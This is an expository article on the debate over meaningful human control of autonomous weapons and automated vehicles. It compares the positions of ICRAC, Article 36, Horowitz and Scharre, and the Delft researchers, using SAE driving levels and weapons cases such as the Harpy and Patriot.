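# Meaningful human control over autonomous weapons and vehicles: how much must the human know?

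## Autonomous weapons, automated driving and the idea of meaningful human control

Meaningful human control is a standard that campaigners, governments and researchers have proposed for machines that can attack a target or drive a car without a person directing each step. It calls for human control that keeps people able to direct such a system and answerable for what it does. There is still no agreement on what kind of control does this, and much of the dispute is about what the person in charge must know about the machine, the target or the road, and the wider circumstances. The idea began in arms control in 2013, and researchers on automated driving began using it in 2017.

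### Weapons that select their own targets

An autonomous weapon, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human action. The US Department of Defense adopted nearly the same wording in a 2012 directive. Scharre and Horowitz (2015) shifted the emphasis to the person in *An Introduction to Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, written for the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. They define a weapon as autonomous if it is meant to strike targets that no human has specifically decided to strike.

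Their clearest example is the Harpy, an Israeli weapon for destroying radars. The operator launches it into a general area, where it flies a search pattern. When it detects a radar that meets its programmed criteria, it dives into the radar and destroys it. The operator knows the kind of target and the area, but not which radar the Harpy will hit. By 2015 Israel had sold the weapon to Turkey, South Korea, India and China.

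The American HARM, an older kind of missile, also homes in on radars, but it stays in the air for about four and a half minutes, compared with at least 2.7 hours for the Harpy. A crew that fires a HARM must already know of a particular radar, or the missile will probably run out of fuel and miss. A searching weapon therefore differs from an ordinary homing missile in how much the person knows at launch. Scharre and Horowitz point out that its sensor need not be more sophisticated than the homing missile's.

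Military writers describe the human role in relation to a "loop" of decision and action. With a human in the loop, the weapon attacks only targets that a person has chosen. With a human on the loop, the weapon picks the targets while a person watches and can halt it. With a human out of the loop, as with the Harpy, nobody can monitor the weapon's choice of target and intervene. At least 30 countries had or were developing on-the-loop defences when Scharre and Horowitz counted them. These defences include the American Patriot and Aegis systems, which can shoot at incoming missiles faster than a person could approve each shot. The supervisor may be too slow to prevent a first wrong shot, but can stop the ones after it.

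### What automated driving leaves to the driver

The usual vocabulary for cars comes from *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), in which the engineering standards body SAE International sorts driving automation into six levels. A one-page chart of the levels (SAE International, 2021) adds typical features and the duties of the person in the driver's seat.

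| Level | Name | Typical feature | What the person must do |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No driving automation | Automatic emergency braking | Drive |
| 1 | Driver assistance | Lane centring, or cruise control that adapts to traffic | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 2 | Partial driving automation | Both of these at the same time | Drive and supervise constantly |
| 3 | Conditional driving automation | Traffic jam chauffeur | Take over when the system requests it |
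| 4 | High driving automation | Local driverless taxi | Nothing, while the feature operates |
| 5 | Full driving automation | As level 4, but everywhere and in all conditions | Nothing |

Level 2 is awkward because the car steers and manages its own speed, yet the person is still driving, in the chart's words, "even if your feet are off the pedals and you are not steering". The driver must supervise constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. The driver cannot wait for a prompt, because noticing that something has gone wrong is part of the job.

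At level 3, the person is not driving while the feature is on, even if they are in the driver's seat, but they must take over when the system requests it. Inside Autonomous Vehicles reports in *SAE updates its levels of driving automation* that they may get at least a few seconds to prepare. SAE International calls this person the "fallback-ready user" and says that if they do not respond, the car might, for instance, stop in its lane. Unlike a level 2 driver, who has to keep track of the road the whole time, a level 3 user may have to work out what is happening on it within seconds.

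The levels apply to features rather than whole cars, so one vehicle can operate at level 2 for part of a trip and at level 3 for another. A person who does not know which feature is on does not know which duty they have. The levels also describe the role a person is meant to have, whatever that person is doing. SAE International gives the example of a driver who stops monitoring the road while adaptive cruise control is running. That driver still has the role of driver, "even while s/he is neglecting it". The levels therefore specify who is supposed to be watching, but the standard does not address whether people can watch a machine for an hour when they seldom need to intervene. SAE International left this out deliberately because it intended the standard to be descriptive, not prescriptive. The standard also advises against using the term "control", along with "autonomous" and "self-driving".

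SAE International reserves the term "automated driving system" for levels 3 to 5, but researchers at Delft University of Technology in the Netherlands, who have done much of the work on meaningful human control in traffic, also use it for partial automation.

### Awareness and responsibility

Situation awareness has three steps: perceiving what is happening, understanding what it means, and anticipating what comes next. For example, a driver sees brake lights, understands that the traffic ahead is stopping, and anticipates that the gap will close within seconds. One step doesn't always lead immediately to the next. A driver who glances up from a phone may see the lights at once but need a moment to work out what they mean.

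Decisional awareness is a wider concept, covering what a person knows and consciously attends to when deciding to use, supervise or override a system. This includes the system itself, the situation, and the fact that they are deciding. A driver can know the road without understanding the car's system. *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) opens its argument with a 2016 case in which a driver died in a car in autonomous mode after the system misclassified a large white truck as part of the sky. A person watching the road might see such a truck in good time, but only a person who also understood the system's limits would have reason to expect that the car might not brake for it.

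A responsibility gap is a case in which harm occurs and no one can fairly be held responsible for it. Autonomous systems can create such gaps because the person who launched or supervised the machine may not have chosen what it did, foreseen it or had any chance to stop it. Philosophers distinguish several kinds of responsibility gap. Horowitz and Scharre (2015) write in *Meaningful Human Control in Weapon Systems* that worry about these gaps was a main motive for demanding meaningful human control over weapons.

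### Where the phrase came from

Horowitz and Scharre credit the first use of the phrase "meaningful human control" to Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation that works against weapons it considers unacceptable, during a dispute with the UK government. In March 2013 a defence minister, Lord Astor, told the House of Lords that the operation of weapons systems would "always be under human control". But in a 2011 doctrine note, the Ministry of Defence had described it as only a small technical step to let an unmanned aircraft fire based on its own sensors, without referring to higher human authority. The ministry thought this would be entirely legal, provided the controlling system properly weighed the principles of the law of war.

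Article 36's *Killer Robots* (2013), published that April, was the reply. Nobody expects a weapon to operate without a human setting some parameters of its mission, the group argued, so a promise of "human control" in that thin sense rules out nothing. It also objected to treating the law as a software problem. To judge whether the expected harm to civilians is excessive in relation to the military advantage, somebody has to make a moral decision, and Article 36 held that the law depends on humans making it. Control therefore had to be meaningful, and the group set out three requirements, adding that there might be others:

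- The operator, and others responsible for planning the attack, need adequate information. This covers the target area, the reasons for suggesting any specific object as a target, the aims of the mission, and the immediate and longer-term effects of the weapon in that setting.
- A human operator must initiate the attack by a positive action.
- The people who assess the information and carry out the attack must be accountable for the outcome.

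All three apply to each individual attack. One attack may include several target objects, but Article 36 holds that control stops being meaningful once a weapon carries out multiple attacks that each require timely thought about the target, context and effects.

The information requirement is by far the most detailed of the three, but the word "adequate" doesn't specify how much information is enough. Article 36 (2014) came closer to a test in a memorandum for diplomats a year later. It said that those who plan or decide on an attack should know enough to predict how the weapon will operate and what it will do in that attack, so that they can make the legal judgements themselves. Its worked example was the sensor-fused weapon, which a commander fires over a chosen area. The sensors search for something like the heat of a combat vehicle's engine, and the weapon strikes the first object that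 matches. A tractor, a lorry or a school bus might also match. If the area is small and fixed and the search is short, the commander can be expected to know what else is there. The commander will know less about this as the area and the search time increase.

Scharre and Horowitz judge the same weapon less harshly, classing it with ordinary guided munitions. They observe that it cannot loiter, so whoever fires it must already know of a specific group of enemy vehicles. Both they and Article 36 judge the weapon by what the commander knows. Scharre and Horowitz are satisfied if the commander knows about the enemy vehicles, but Article 36 also wants the commander to know what else could set the weapon off, and it complained that neither manufacturers nor states had published that information.

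The phrase reached diplomats within months. The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW) is a UN treaty that prohibits or restricts weapons states consider excessively injurious or indiscriminate. At a CCW meeting in November 2013, Human Rights Watch (2013) called for meaningful human control over "targeting and kill decisions", and the member states agreed to hold a first meeting of experts on autonomous weapons in May 2014. Article 36's *Autonomous weapons, meaningful human control and the CCW* reports that 87 countries sent delegations to the May meeting. In its opening statement there, Article 36 proposed that the talks focus on the need for meaningful human control.

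Boulanin and Grip, in *Humanitarian arms control*, a chapter for the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute, record that Austria, Germany and Sweden called it unacceptable to delegate lethal force to a machine and emphasised meaningful human control over the decision. The Czech Republic instead argued that weapons that exceed human abilities might reduce human losses and collateral damage. At the CCW meeting in November 2014, the Netherlands asked for more work on the concept in relation to targeting. At a side event, Boillot (2014), in *Remarks on autonomous weapons systems at CCW, 13 Nov 2014*, quoted the chair's report on the May talks, which said that many speakers had found the notion potentially useful.

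The term was useful but unclear. Article 36 itself accepted "significant", "appropriate", "proper" and "necessary" as words for the same or a similar idea. Horowitz and Scharre warned that without a definition the term risked being "only a pleasant-sounding catchphrase". They proposed one based on informed, conscious decisions by trained people using properly tested weapons.

Engineers, philosophers and psychologists at Delft extended the idea of meaningful human control to automated driving in a joint project that ran from 2017 to 2021. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven published the philosophical account behind it in February 2018. They started from the debate on weapons but wanted an account that also covered civilian machines, and they discussed self-driving cars in the last part of their paper. They proposed that a system is under meaningful human control when it responds to the relevant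 human reasons and when its outcomes can be traced back to at least one person involved in its design or use. The project team tried to put these two conditions into terms that engineers and policymakers could use for road traffic.

### The button and the light

A person can be in the loop without controlling anything that matters. Article 36's *Structuring debate on autonomous weapons systems* (2013), a memorandum for the November meeting of the CCW, gives the standard illustration, in which someone presses a fire button every time a light comes on and has no other information. In Horowitz and Scharre's version, the person is in a room with a light bulb, and a weapon fires at each press.

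A human fires every shot in this arrangement, which even meets Article 36's demand for a positive human action. But the person does not know why the light came on, where the weapon is pointing or who is standing near the target, and so never has grounds for declining to press the button. A second button marked "do not fire" would not help, because the person would have no reason to choose one over the other. Because the person lacks this information, it would also be hard to hold them fairly accountable for a massacre.

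A person can rely on a machine's signals and still exercise judgment. Horowitz and Scharre show this with the example of a fighter pilot who fires at an aircraft too distant to see. Everything the pilot knows about the target comes from sensors and computers, and after launch a computer guides the missile. But the pilot decides whether to attack by weighing the aircraft's altitude and speed, its response to electronic identification, and the overall situation. The button-presser makes much the same hand movement but has no such information to judge with.

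Horowitz and Scharre go further and count the supervisors of automatic missile defences as in control, even though they don't press a button for each target. The supervisors set the rules of engagement, decide when to switch the system on, and can turn it off. If that is right, pressing a button for every shot is not necessary for control, just as it is not sufficient. Article 36 insists on a positive action to start each attack. Missile defences meet that requirement only if a whole barrage of incoming missiles counts as one attack, and the group called for more discussion of where an individual attack begins and ends.

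A level 2 driver who touches the wheel whenever a reminder chimes, without looking up, is likewise in the loop but not meaningfully in control. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven add that information alone may not give such a person meaningful control, because someone well placed to intervene can still lack the psychological capacity to respond properly in the circumstances, or misjudge what the system can do.

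The person must therefore know something and be able to use that knowledge, but how much they must know, about what, and when are all unsettled. A commander might know the enemy's exact position and have no idea what else the weapon's sensor would accept as a target. A commander using a sensor-fused weapon must know enough at launch, because nothing can be changed afterwards. For the Brimstone, a British anti-tank missile that can search for targets by itself, the rules of engagement in Afghanistan required a human to monitor the engagement until impact. A level 2 driver must know the state of the road at every moment, while a level 3 user must know it within seconds of a request. Views on meaningful human control differ over how to answer these questions for all of these people at once.

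## The view that the operator must be fully aware of each attack

The International Committee for Robot Arms Control (ICRAC), a group of scholars who want tight limits on autonomous weapons, holds the strictest view, that a person must make the decision to kill afresh for every attack, knowing what is happening in the target area and still able to call the attack off. According to *On banning autonomous weapon systems* (Asaro, 2012), the philosopher of technology Peter Asaro formed the group in September 2009 with Jürgen Altmann, Noel Sharkey and Robert Sparrow. Their mission statement proposed that machines "should not be allowed to make the decision to kill people".

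### ICRAC's three conditions

ICRAC put its standard to diplomats at the first CCW meeting of experts on autonomous weapons. In a statement of 14 May, ICRAC (2014) listed three "minimum necessary conditions for meaningful control":

- Whoever commands or operates the weapon needs "full contextual and situational awareness of the target area", and must also notice and respond to anything that changes after the planning stage.
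- There must be "active cognitive participation in the attack". The person needs enough time to deliberate on what the target is, whether attacking it is necessary and appropriate, and what incidental or accidental effects the attack may have.
- There must be a means of suspending or aborting the attack rapidly.

The awareness condition is meant to prevent attacks based on partial or outdated information. A year after Article 36 asked for "adequate" information, ICRAC asked for full awareness and wanted the operator to keep observing the situation after the planning was over.

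The deliberation condition rules out the person who presses a button whenever a light comes on. Asaro had already described a more realistic case, in which a poorly trained person must authorise each target in a list streamed to a screen. Without time or relevant information, or under extreme stress, such a person "may be no better than an automaton". Asaro blames the designers too, because anyone who builds a system in which such decisions are likely has acted irresponsibly.

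The other two conditions are worth having only if the operator can also abort the attack. An operator who sees that something has changed and concludes that the attack is now wrong cannot stop it if the weapon accepts no further commands.

From the start, ICRAC allowed a possible exception for systems such as Phalanx, C-RAM and Mantis, which shoot down incoming shells and missiles. It said that they may be acceptable when used defensively against military objects. These systems repeat a small set of programmed actions in uncluttered surroundings, with very little risk to civilians, while people watch constantly and can shut them down. No crew can deliberate about each incoming shell, so ICRAC was relaxing the deliberation condition where the target was a munition.

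### Asaro's case for a decision each time

The argument for this standard is partly legal. The law of war requires soldiers to distinguish civilians from combatants and to avoid disproportionate harm, and Asaro argues that nobody can apply either rule without interpreting it. For example, civilians lose their protection while they take a direct part in hostilities. Red Cross guidance sets three tests for this: the act must be likely to do enough harm, it must cause that harm directly, and its purpose must be to support one side against the other. Whoever applies the tests has to understand the tactical situation, the likely consequences of the act, and the intentions of the person being assessed.

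Asaro concludes that the law imposes a duty to consider the lives at stake, and that running a calculation does not fulfil it. Because only a responsible agent can take on this duty, a commander can delegate it to a subordinate, whom the commander must then oversee, but not to a machine. Asaro therefore holds that nobody may take human lives without an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force".

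The roboticist Ronald Arkin has proposed the opposite approach, programming the law into the weapon as constraints that block forbidden attacks. He argues that such a weapon might obey the law better than soldiers do, partly because it could sacrifice itself where a soldier would not. Asaro replies that even if a machine could make these decisions well, it would not follow that it should make them. He argues that even a process "measurably better than human performance" should be subject to human review, and that a machine that good could advise soldiers instead of replacing them.

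One objection to this reply is that a person who reviews a machine that makes better decisions than people do will sometimes overrule it when it was right, and some of those mistakes will kill people. Anyone who judges weapons only by the number of wrongful deaths will find that hard to accept. The lawyers Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman call the objection to removing humans a moral principle "that one either accepts or does not". Asaro answers that the principle is already implicit in the law of war, whose drafters wrote it for human agents and expected them to use judgment and compassion.

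### The argument from dignity

Another argument concerns the person under attack. In *Autonomous weapons* (2014), the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), a separate body from ICRAC, relayed some experts' claim that how people are killed matters even when they are lawful targets. Two days after announcing its conditions, ICRAC (2014) extended the point to nonlethal force, saying that coercing people on a machine's decision offends human dignity. Human Rights Watch objects that the algorithms "reduce people to data points".

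In *What Makes Human Control over Weapon Systems "Meaningful"?*, written for ICRAC in 2019, ICRAC members Amoroso and Tamburrini argue that when a human decides whether to kill, the person about to die can still appeal to the shared humanity of the people on the other side, which is impossible with an autonomous weapon. ICRAC developed the argument in its *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), which Asaro delivered at the UN. According to the statement, someone who attacks a tank aims to remove a threat and accepts that the crew may die. A weapon that seeks out people is meant to destroy them, and whoever designs it has in effect "pre-authorized" the killing before anyone knows who the victims will be.

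The dignity argument has critics, including the philosopher Dieter Birnbacher, as Amanda Sharkey (2018) acknowledges in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*. It is also unclear how widely the argument applies. Christof Heyns, a former UN special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, called force delivered by unmanned systems an "affront to human dignity", but the ICRC (2018) notes that he was writing about law enforcement. Some states later took up this reasoning in the CCW talks. In war, gunners who shell a trench don't consider each soldier in it individually either. Dignity is a strong reason to keep people from becoming the targets of automated weapons, but a weaker reason to require full awareness of every attack, and it hardly applies to a weapon that targets unmanned radars.

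### Why the judgment must come late

Asaro's principle specifies who must decide and how often, but is fairly open about when. He quotes Brian Burridge, a British commander in the Iraq war, who held that "the last assessment" falls to the person at the end of the chain. Someone who launches a missile and walks away might claim to be that person. The case for judgment near the time of attack depends more on the claim that proportionality cannot be judged in advance.

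Proportionality requires weighing harm to civilians against military advantage. Both can change after launch, since civilians may arrive or leave and a target can lose its military value within hours. ICRAC told the 2014 meeting that conflict is full of unexpected circumstances "that require last minute changes of plan", and that an enemy who adapts could trick a weapon into firing at the wrong thing.

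A machine could in principle redo the calculation on arrival, so changing circumstances alone would not require a human. ICRAC therefore also holds that these judgments "are not reducible to calculation". Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic similarly argue in *Killer Robots and the Concept of Meaningful Human Control* (2016) that such decisions need "prudential judgment", the ability to apply broad principles and past experience to a particular situation, which takes more than numerical analysis. If circumstances can change and the judgment can't be reduced to calculation, a person has to make it close to the time of the attack. Someone who thinks calculation is enough could leave the judgment to the weapon, and a commander could make it at launch if circumstances were expected to hold steady.

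### A bus on the road

Suppose a commander launches a loitering munition, a weapon that circles over an area until it finds a target, against an army lorry on a road outside a town. The road is otherwise clear at launch. When the weapon finds the lorry half an hour later, a civilian bus is coming up behind the lorry.

If the weapon operates alone, it dives when its sensor matches the lorry to its target profile. The commander's judgment may have been sound for an empty road, but nobody has judged the attack that takes place.

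To meet the awareness condition, an operator needs a live view wide enough to show the bus before it reaches the lorry. A camera zoomed in on the target could show the bus too late. The operator must also recognise the vehicle as a civilian bus that probably has passengers, and it would help to know whether this is a regular route on which more buses may follow.

Deliberation is harder because the bus does not automatically make the attack unlawful. The operator has to ask what destroying the lorry is worth at that moment, how many passengers might die, and what would happen if the weapon missed. A lorry about to launch a rocket at a town may justify a risk that a lorry carrying blankets does not. The operator should also notice that the weapon can keep circling until the bus has passed. Someone with three seconds to decide, or a dozen other munitions to watch, is unlikely to consider all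 of this.

To meet the abort condition, the operator needs a radio link that works almost until impact and a weapon that can break off its attack on command. If the enemy jams the link, the operator loses both the view of the target and the ability to abort. The weapon would presumably have to call off its attack whenever it lost contact, which gives the enemy an easy way to defeat it.

### Sharkey's levels of control

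The 2014 conditions describe full control but do not rank lesser degrees of it. In 2018, Noel Sharkey, then chair of ICRAC, provided a scale for doing so in *Guidelines for the human control of weapons systems*. He adapted it from research on how people supervise machines. Amoroso and Tamburrini adopted the scale a year later, with small changes to levels 4 and 5, but reached more lenient conclusions.

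| Level | Who does what | Sharkey | Amoroso and Tamburrini |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | A human selects the target and starts the attack | Ideal | Normal rule |
| 2 | A program suggests targets and a human chooses among them | Acceptable if the human really deliberates | Normal rule |
| 3 | A program selects the target and a human must approve it | Unacceptable | Possible for targets known in advance, or where there are no civilians |
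| 4 | A program selects and attacks unless a human stops it | Unacceptable | Possible for defending inhabited sites and vehicles |
| 5 | A program selects and attacks with no further human involvement | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

Sharkey draws the line between levels 2 and 3 for psychological reasons. People have a fast, automatic way of reasoning and a slow, deliberate one, which stress or time pressure easily disrupts. When people reason fast, they suppress doubt, invent intentions and ignore missing evidence. They also tend to accept whatever a computer suggests, which is called automation bias. In Sharkey's example, a man firing a rifle looks hostile until the observer looks around and sees that he is shooting at a wolf among his goats. At level 3, the operator sees one proposed target and a request for approval, and may never check the surroundings. Level 2 has a similar weakness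 if the program ranks its suggestions, because a hurried operator will tend to take the top one.

Sharkey also faults level 4 because the attack goes ahead unless somebody objects, whereas the law presumes in favour of protecting civilians. In the bus example, an operator who was distracted for a few seconds would have allowed the attack by doing nothing.

Sharkey also tightened the wording of the conditions. The operator must have full awareness "at the time of initiating a specific attack", a timing that the 2014 statement had only implied. The changes to watch for include changes in the targets' legitimacy.

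Amoroso and Tamburrini think that one strict rule for every weapon and every use would be "overly restrictive". They would make levels 1 and 2 the default and let states agree on exceptions, depending on what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. Loitering, swarming and learned decision-making make a weapon less predictable, so a weapon with these features needs more human control. The munition above the road would stay at level 1 or 2.

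### ICRAC's position in 2025 and 2026

ICRAC has since narrowed what it would forbid, but it has not published a replacement for the three conditions. In 2014 it urged states to consider an "absolute and preemptive prohibition" of autonomous weapons, possibly with an exception for purely defensive systems. Its 2025 statement on ethics followed the Red Cross's two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the rest. The Red Cross wants to ban weapons whose effects the operator cannot adequately predict and weapons that target people, as Al-Monitor (2026) reported. ICRAC now accepts that a regulated weapon may select military vehicles and installations by itself if humans "can safely supervise" it. It rules out automated attacks on people, and on civilian objects even where the law would allow an attack.

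Safe supervision seems looser than active participation in each attack, since it could allow a supervised autonomous weapon to target an army lorry alone on a road. But ICRAC still reserves judgments of proportionality for humans, and the supervisor would have to make one if a civilian bus were approaching the lorry. They can only do so if they know the bus is there, so much of the original awareness condition still applies wherever civilians might turn up.

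In a companion paper, *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025), ICRAC discussed software that produces lists of targets faster than humans can check whether they are lawful. A person using such software can be formally in charge of every strike without meeting the deliberation condition. ICRAC does not appear to have revised its standard in 2026. That August, Stop Killer Robots (2026), a campaign ICRAC co-founded, complained that the treaty talks had become so focused on legal compliance that the wider importance of meaningful human control "risks being downplayed".

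### The objection from past wars

The main objection is that soldiers have rarely met this standard in war. Horowitz and Scharre point out that since at least the catapult, soldiers have attacked without perfect knowledge of the target area and without being able to call back what they launched.

Holders of this view reply that past practice does not justify letting machines select targets. Asaro concedes that mines, certain guided missiles and some automatic defences already work without a specific human decision, but argues that the existence of a technology does not make its use acceptable. States agreed to ban landmines and cluster munitions that armies were already using. Asaro also rejects human failure under pressure as a benchmark, arguing that even if haste and stress can reduce a soldier to the level of a machine, this is no reason to "lower our standards".

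Not knowing what will happen to a target is also different from not knowing what the target will be. A catapult crew chose where to aim. Amoroso and Tamburrini make a similar point about modern fire-and-forget missiles, most of which lock onto a target that a person has already picked. They count even a salvo fired at a particular line of tanks as human selection, although the missiles divide the tanks among themselves. They do not say the same of the Brimstone missile when it searches a designated box for its own targets. An early version worked only in this way, and the Royal Air Force, which also had doubts, asked in 2007 for laser guidance so that a person could choose the target.

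This answers the claim that custom has already settled the matter, but the 2014 wording still has a problem. ICRAC offered its conditions as the minimum for meaningful control, and an ordinary artillery shell fails the abort condition even though a person aimed it. Crootof (2016), in *A Meaningful Floor for "Meaningful Human Control"*, sees "little doubt" that a trained and informed person who approves a weapon's every action is in control, but warns that requiring such approval would be dangerous in cyber defence, where attacks move faster than people can. Amoroso and Tamburrini accept that a uniform rule could outlaw weapons whose legality nobody has disputed. They would keep the strict levels as the default and make states justify each departure.

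## Horowitz and Scharre's view: an informed decision with sufficient information

Paul Scharre led the Pentagon team that wrote the 2012 directive on autonomous weapons, and Michael Horowitz later worked in the office that rewrote it. In March 2015, they proposed that people have meaningful control over a weapon when they make an informed, conscious decision to use it and know enough to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also want the weapon tested and its operators trained. They reject ICRAC's standard of full awareness of the target area because armies have almost never met it.

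### What control would add to the law

The law of war already constrains every attack, so Horowitz and Scharre ask what "meaningful human control" adds. They find two answers among the people who use the phrase.

Some treat meaningful human control as a principle for designing and using weapons so that people can comply with existing law. On this view, the same legal rules apply whether a soldier attacks in person, fires from an unmanned vehicle or deploys a weapon that picks its own targets, and human control helps people follow those rules without adding a new one.

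Others take what Horowitz and Scharre call a "more maximalist position". They think the existing rules are necessary but not enough, so a weapon that could meet them all would still be illegal if nobody had meaningful control over it. Meaningful human control would then be a separate principle, alongside distinction and proportionality. Horowitz and Scharre count Asaro's view as a version of this position. He claims that the law already implies the principle.

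Horowitz and Scharre challenge the maximalists to say what problem would remain if an autonomous weapon could meet every existing rule. They find three such problems in the literature.

The main concern is accountability, because a weapon that complies with the law when it works could still create a responsibility gap when it fails and strikes the wrong target.

Moral responsibility is a separate problem. A machine is not a moral agent, so if someone uses an autonomous weapon as a tool to commit a war crime, that person is responsible for the crime. Horowitz and Scharre want people to remain responsible in this way. They also note the argument that people should make judgments of proportionality even if a machine could make them lawfully.

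The remaining problem is controllability. A weapon that is legal when it works can still be unsafe, because an autonomous weapon that fails could attack many wrong targets. Armies generally don't want weapons they can't control, but some tolerate more risk than others, and a country that fears falling behind may tolerate more than it otherwise would.

Horowitz and Scharre do not choose between the two readings. They hold that a useful definition must address all three problems whichever reading is right. However, they write that control should fundamentally help people use weapons in line with international law, which sounds closer to the first reading.

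### The catapult and the stone

They also argue that states will not support a definition that outlaws weapons in uncontroversial use, including some that make civilian casualties less likely. Two of ICRAC's conditions would outlaw such weapons. The awareness condition excludes weapons as old as the catapult, and the abort condition excludes even thrown rocks, because only some modern weapons let a commander redirect or abort them in flight.

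Scharre had made the point a year earlier in *Autonomy, "Killer Robots," and Human Control in the Use of Force*, writing that ICRAC's conditions, if states adopted them and read them strictly, would ban "virtually every weapon since the invention of the catapult". Heather Roff, who helped Article 36 develop its concept from 2014, argues similarly in CERL's *Magnifying human confusion* that no weapon, from the sling to the nuclear missile, has stayed under anyone's physical control after release. Wood (2026), in *Ethics and Information Technology*, calls some strict versions of the requirement "bans in disguise" because they implicitly forbid anyone to use an autonomous system fully autonomously.

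The other half of the objection is that if control in ICRAC's sense has hardly ever existed in war, losing it cannot be what is new about autonomous weapons. Scharre thinks they are new because the machine selects the target, whether or not a person is watching and can step in.

Like Horowitz and Scharre, Amoroso and Tamburrini stress who selects the target, so the two sides disagree more about what follows from autonomy in weapons than about what is new in it. ICRAC would allow an attack only if the operator is aware of the situation and able to abort, while Horowitz and Scharre examine what people already know when they use weapons that nobody objects to.

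### Five cases

At one extreme, a person kills an enemy with a sword, an axe or bare hands. Horowitz and Scharre call this the "Platonic form" of meaningful human control, and each of their five cases departs from it.

Horowitz and Scharre consider a ground assault in which no machines are involved. A commander decides whether to send a squad into a building to kill enemy combatants. Senior commanders have time to think through the consequences of their orders, but they will not be in the room. The soldier who goes in sees the person there and may have a fraction of a second to tell a civilian from a combatant. Horowitz and Scharre ask whether control lies in the rules of engagement, the order to attack or each soldier's shot, and they regard all three decisions as meaningful.

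At the other extreme, a pilot who fires at an enemy aircraft beyond visual range relies entirely on machines for information about the target and may have only seconds to judge whether the attack is lawful and appropriate.

An air-to-ground strike can take three forms, and different people make the main judgment in each. If the target is fixed and planned in advance, lawyers, staff officers and commanders may have chosen and approved it, leaving the pilot to carry out the attack. Sensor pods and computers then find the exact target and supply all the information the pilot has before releasing the weapon. If a threat appears during the mission, the pilot may have to decide alone and very quickly. When the aircraft is supporting troops, a qualified controller on the ground may make the main decision. In all three cases, computers help find the target and guide the weapon.

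At sea, commanders who fire missiles or torpedoes usually rely on computers to find and identify the target. The commander selects the target, and computers then steer the munition. Commanders depend on machines most when the target is out of sight, as when one ship fires at another or launches a cruise missile at a target on land.

Defensive systems leave the most to the machine, because it both detects incoming missiles, rockets or aircraft and fires at them. The supervisors know the rules of engagement they have set, why they switched the system on, and whatever they can observe while it runs. Horowitz and Scharre think this knowledge is enough for control.

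### What "sufficient" means

From these cases they draw three components of meaningful human control:

- Operators make informed, conscious decisions about the use of weapons.
- Operators have sufficient information to ensure that what they are doing is lawful, given what they know about the target, the weapon and the context.
- Developers design and test the weapon, and armed forces train the operators, so that the operators can control it effectively.

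The first component excludes the person who fires whenever a light comes on. It covers part of decisional awareness, because the operator must know that they are making a decision and what it is about. The second component sets how much the operator must know. The third deals mainly with controllability. Here Horowitz and Scharre borrow from the Pentagon's 2012 directive, which calls for realistic tests against adversaries who adapt, time limits on the system's operation, and clear procedures for switching functions on and off.

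Horowitz and Scharre prefer Article 36's "adequate" information to ICRAC's "full" awareness, and they say more about what would be adequate. In their view, a person needs enough information about the target, the weapon and the context to make an informed decision about whether the attack is lawful. How much is enough depends on the task. Someone firing at a warship far from any other vessel may need to know only a few things, while someone firing into a town needs to know much more.

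No single person has to know all of it. The pilot on a planned strike may rely on the lawyers and commanders who approved the target, just as soldiers entering a building rely on whoever ordered the assault. Each person remains accountable for their own part. Horowitz and Scharre add that relying on others does not mean "blind trust or abrogating moral judgment". A pilot who found a crowd of children at the target presumably could not justify releasing the bomb by citing the lawyers' approval.

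Dividing knowledge in this way works because a person makes each part of the decision. If the pilot did not choose the target, somebody else did and can be held accountable for the choice. With an autonomous weapon, the commander knows the type of target and the area, and the designers know the software, but nobody has decided to attack a particular lorry or radar. Horowitz and Scharre reply in part through the third component, since a trained commander who understands a well-tested weapon knows what kind of target it will attack. But they admit that accountability needs further research, and they leave open whether control has to apply to each attack, as Article 36 says, or could also lie in the rules of engagement or the weapon's design.

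### Usual or acceptable?

Horowitz and Scharre derive their standard from what armies do, but a military practice can last for decades and still be wrong. In *Meaningful Human Control, Artificial Intelligence and Autonomous Weapons*, Roff and Moyes (2016) put to diplomats the open question of how far current practice should shape expectations for the future when control over existing weapons is already limited.

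The two reasons for rejecting ICRAC's standard are that states would refuse to outlaw their own missiles and that a standard almost nobody has met cannot show what is new about autonomy. Someone could accept both and still think that control over cruise missiles has always been too loose. To get from the five cases to a standard, Horowitz and Scharre must also claim that the people in all of them are properly in control. For the defensive systems, they support this claim by observing that such systems have existed for decades without raising significant questions about their legality or appropriateness.

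Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts think the problem is that armed forces have come to accept a reduced human role as appropriate without ever openly deciding that it was. For *Meaning-less Human Control* (2021), they catalogued 28 air defence systems and examined several cases in which such systems had brought down civilian or friendly aircraft. They found that as machines took over more tasks, operators moved from active control to passive supervision, in roles that were "minimal but impossibly complex". Specialists in human-machine interaction knew about these difficulties, but they led only to tactical changes. In *Practice-Based and Public-Deliberative Normativity* (2023), Bode extends the argument to weapon design and crew training, which also shape what people come to see as normal. If this is right, a standard for human control that is based on practice will drop whenever armed forces reduce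 the human role.

Horowitz and Scharre's paper lends some support to the complaint. Their real-world example of an accountability gap is the Patriot air defence system, which shot down friendly aircraft in 2003. Patriot is one of the supervised defensive systems that they elsewhere count as under meaningful control.

Horowitz and Scharre can reply that the Patriot crews arguably fell short of the third component, which requires operators to know how a weapon will behave and where its limits are. Scharre thought that the people using Patriot had not completely understood how it worked, and named this as a major factor in the shootdowns. The three components can therefore be used to condemn an existing practice as well as describe one. But then the claim that operators in all five cases have effective control holds only where the training and testing are good enough.

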